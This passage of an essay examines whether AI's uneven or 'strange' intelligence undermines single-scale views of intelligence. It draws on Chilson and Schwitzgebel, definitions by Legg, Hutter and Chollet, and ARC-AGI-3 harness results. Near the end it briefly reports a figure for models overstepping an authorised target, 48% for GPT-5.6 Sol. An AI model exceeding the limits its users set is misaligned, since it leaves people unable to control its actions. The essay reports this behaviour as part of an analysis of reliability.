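A system with an ability of 9 now solves the hard problem half the time and fails the easy one about once in 1,100 attempts. A slip could explain one silly answer but not ten in a row, and 33 of the models in Wunderlich's test got the car-wash question wrong all ten times. If some of those models can also do difficult mathematics, we have to abandon the single scale, or at least the assumption that tasks easy for people are easy for models.

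The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we must abandon the idea of a single scale of intelligence. In their view, the usual story that AI progresses from narrow systems through human-level ones to superintelligence assumes such a scale, and so does talk of intelligence growing exponentially, since only a quantity can grow exponentially.

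They argue, in part, that "human level" is a poor yardstick. Chess counted as a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it. No one knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses, either. A researcher could list every type of task, give each one a weight and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but an equally sensible list would give a very different number. They also doubt that intelligence is a single thing to measure. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, grasping a cup and solving a verbal puzzle all take intelligence, but they may not draw on a common ability.

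### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information". Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Human intelligence is also limited under this definition, since people can't sense electric fields in water and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea.

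They call an intelligence familiar or strange depending on how closely it resembles ours. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only for outward familiarity. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise warns that people use "alien" for several properties. For example, a system may organise its knowledge by distinctions we don't make and still be comparable with us at planning or learning.

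If AI is strange in this sense, we should expect even a very capable system to fail sometimes at things that seem obvious. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such failures to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks isn't evidence against a system's general intelligence. Nor can we infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

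They are right that one failure doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence. But it can still be some evidence, and how much depends on how closely abilities go together. If two abilities have a correlation of ρ, then under standard statistical assumptions

expected standing on B = ρ × standing on A

where standing is the distance from the average, in standard deviations. A system two standard deviations below average at easy questions would on average be 1.8 below at mathematics if the correlation were 0.9, but only 0.2 below if it were 0.1.

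Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human abilities correlate poorly. Many psychologists disagree, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models on a group of standard benchmarks. But few questions on those benchmarks had a hidden catch, and neither size nor age predicted which models passed Wunderlich's test. Failing the car-wash question is therefore probably weaker evidence about a model's mathematical ability than failing an ordinary school exam would be.

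They also overstate what adversarial images show. They say a fooled classifier is responding reasonably, through an alien process. That explanation fits the images made by Ilyas and colleagues but not Nakkiran's, so "strange" describes only some of these mistakes.

### A definition that can absorb any failure

A critic can object that this account makes a system's intelligence impossible to disprove if every silly answer shows only that the system is strange. People can also use "strange" as an excuse, much like those Kahneman complained about, by applying it to any failure afterwards without having predicted it.

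Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't answer this objection directly, but their remark that generality is "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest" provides the start of a reply. Once a hospital has listed the tasks it needs an assistant to do and the conditions in which it will do them, every failure on that list counts in full, however strange the system is. The definition can also account for brittleness, because the wording of a request is part of the environment. An assistant that totals invoices from one supplier but not from another works in fewer environments than one that handles both.

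This reply depends on a list of goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such list is somewhat arbitrary. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent may therefore only have different lists in mind, and a user learns very little from the claim unless it comes with a list. The label "strange" would also be more informative if it came with predictions. For example, researchers who suspect that self-play leaves Go programs with blind spots can at least say where to look for the next one.

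### What different definitions imply

People might bring an assistant 100 kinds of everyday task. A steady system would succeed at every kind 90% of the time, while an uneven one would always succeed at 95 kinds and always fail at the other five.

| | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 95% |
| Kinds of task it completes at least 99% of the time | 0 | 95 |
| Success on its worst kind of task | 90% | 0% |

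The uneven system has a higher average score, and users can safely give it more tasks, but it does much worse on its weakest task. Definitions of intelligence differ similarly in which of these measures they emphasize.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a kind of average in 2007. For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

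V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts 1/1,024 as much.

No single failure can rule out a high total, but how much a failure lowers the total doesn't match human ideas of what is easy. Checking whether a word is in a list of four takes a short program, so failing at it would lower the total by a relatively large amount. The car-wash question is easy for most people, but a program that simulates cars, streets and people would be extremely long, so failing there would lower the total by almost nothing. Nobody can calculate the total, because no general method finds the shortest program, and its length depends on the programming language. This is a good example of the arbitrary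 weighting that Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are. On this definition, success in mathematics counts for less if it took an enormous amount of mathematical training. Failure on an easy task counts most if the system keeps failing after experience from which a person would have learned. ARC Prize sets a similarly strict standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A single skill that people learn easily and the system can't would therefore disqualify it.

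Others care most about reliable competence at ordinary tasks. Gary Marcus has long been sceptical of deep learning, the method behind language models, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him calling it "superficial" in 2018 because of adversarial images. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, a June 2025 essay on Apple's puzzle experiments, he conceded that many people also fail at a Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He didn't accept this as a defence, because we build computers to do reliably what people do badly. He thinks AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Most people would fail that standard, but it is close to what a buyer wants from software.

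Reliability figures for the newest models are scarce. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives one from OpenAI, for a test with real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%. If it were always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, its single-attempt accuracy would be 62.5%. A model with a high average score can therefore still be wrong some of the time on many questions.

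Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a few silly failures, but not a system that is brilliant in some fields and poor in many others. "Superhuman" is clearest when applied to a task, as in "superhuman at Go".

### Two scores for one model

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much an estimate of ability can depend on test conditions. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward visible notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

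| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

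OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the likely cause in July. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra support the same explanation.

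This is one of the best examples of competence that a test failed to bring out. Neither setting tells the model anything about the games, so the extra success must come from abilities it already had. People who take the test remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence too, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. On that view, the 62.7% result shows a real weakness in keeping notes rather than in working out rules. This weakness may also help explain why a little reasoning was worse than none in the Standard harness, since a model that thinks in private may put less into its notes, though ARC Prize hasn't tested this.

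Comparing scores across conditions is misleading. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. No outside group appears to have verified this, and a harness can supply much more than memory. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

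GPT-6 Astra did better than people on the measure closest to Chollet's definition. In the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But the measure counts only moves within a game, not what the model learned in training or the money spent. That run cost $17,332, whereas human testers received roughly $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

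ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. But the score penalises wasted moves, so OpenAI estimates that the average tester would get 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A perfect score on them is also little evidence that a model will notice an unstated fact in an everyday request, because players know from the start that something is hidden and can experiment until they find it.

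### Why abilities are uneven, and when it matters

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He contrasted it with human development, in which abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. In his 2025 year-in-review, he traced much of the jaggedness to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Models improve sharply at those tasks and similar ones, but much less at others. Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks, because they are nearly always checkable in this way and developers can train on similar material.

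Unlike the word "strange", this explanation predicts that failures will cluster where nobody has built an automatic check, such as in advice that depends on an unstated purpose. The car-wash results fit this prediction but don't confirm it, because a checkable version of that question is easy to write. A proper test would be to train a model on many such questions and see whether it improved on new kinds of hidden constraint or only on the kinds in its training.

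In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined on a single scale, and that AI's effects depend more on its power to change the world than on its intelligence. They also distinguish what a model can do in a test from what organisations can use it for. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was little evidence that it could practise law, which involves much more than answering exam questions. They expect adoption to be slow where errors have serious consequences, partly because reliability lags behind capability.

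Their view explains how a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still be a poor choice for answering a company's phones. But failures on easy tasks still matter for safety, because an uneven system may be powerful in the areas where people give it access, and its mistakes there can do more harm than those of a weaker system.

### Whether simple failures are disappearing

Optimists expect the unevenness to shrink as models improve. Failures on a fixed set of tasks do become rarer. In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

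But the designers of the ARC benchmarks look for tasks that people can do and models can't, and build a new set when models catch up. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original version, and that each task in the next version was solved by at least two members of the public without training. The gap between people and models therefore closes on each version over time and reopens with the next, but neither change shows how often users run into simple failures in ordinary work.

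Progress is less consistent on tests of everyday questions. On Li and colleagues' paired questions, GPT-5.4, from 2026, had a lower selectivity than DeepSeek R1, from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also belongs to a larger class of model. Wrong answers to the car-wash question were rarer in Horrocks's test in May than in Wunderlich's in February, but the wording and the products had changed and the question had become famous, so the improvement may have little to do with better reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over two years. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at understanding what users intend. The figure it gives is for overstepping an authorised target, which fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0%, but a model can understand a limit and still overstep it, so this does not directly measure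 understanding.

Simple failures can become rarer even as a system becomes more uneven. Suppose an old model solves 5% of very hard problems and 80% of easy ones, and a new model solves 97% and 95%. The new model makes a quarter as many easy mistakes. But the old model did worse on the hard problems, as expected, while the new one does slightly worse on the easy ones. Its remaining mistakes will seem stranger, and a user who has watched it prove a theorem will be less likely to check for them.

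To measure the trend properly, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from what people ask, without regard to which ones current models fail. They would also have to keep the tasks secret and give the same ones to each new model several times. No published series of such tests appears to cover the models of late 2026.
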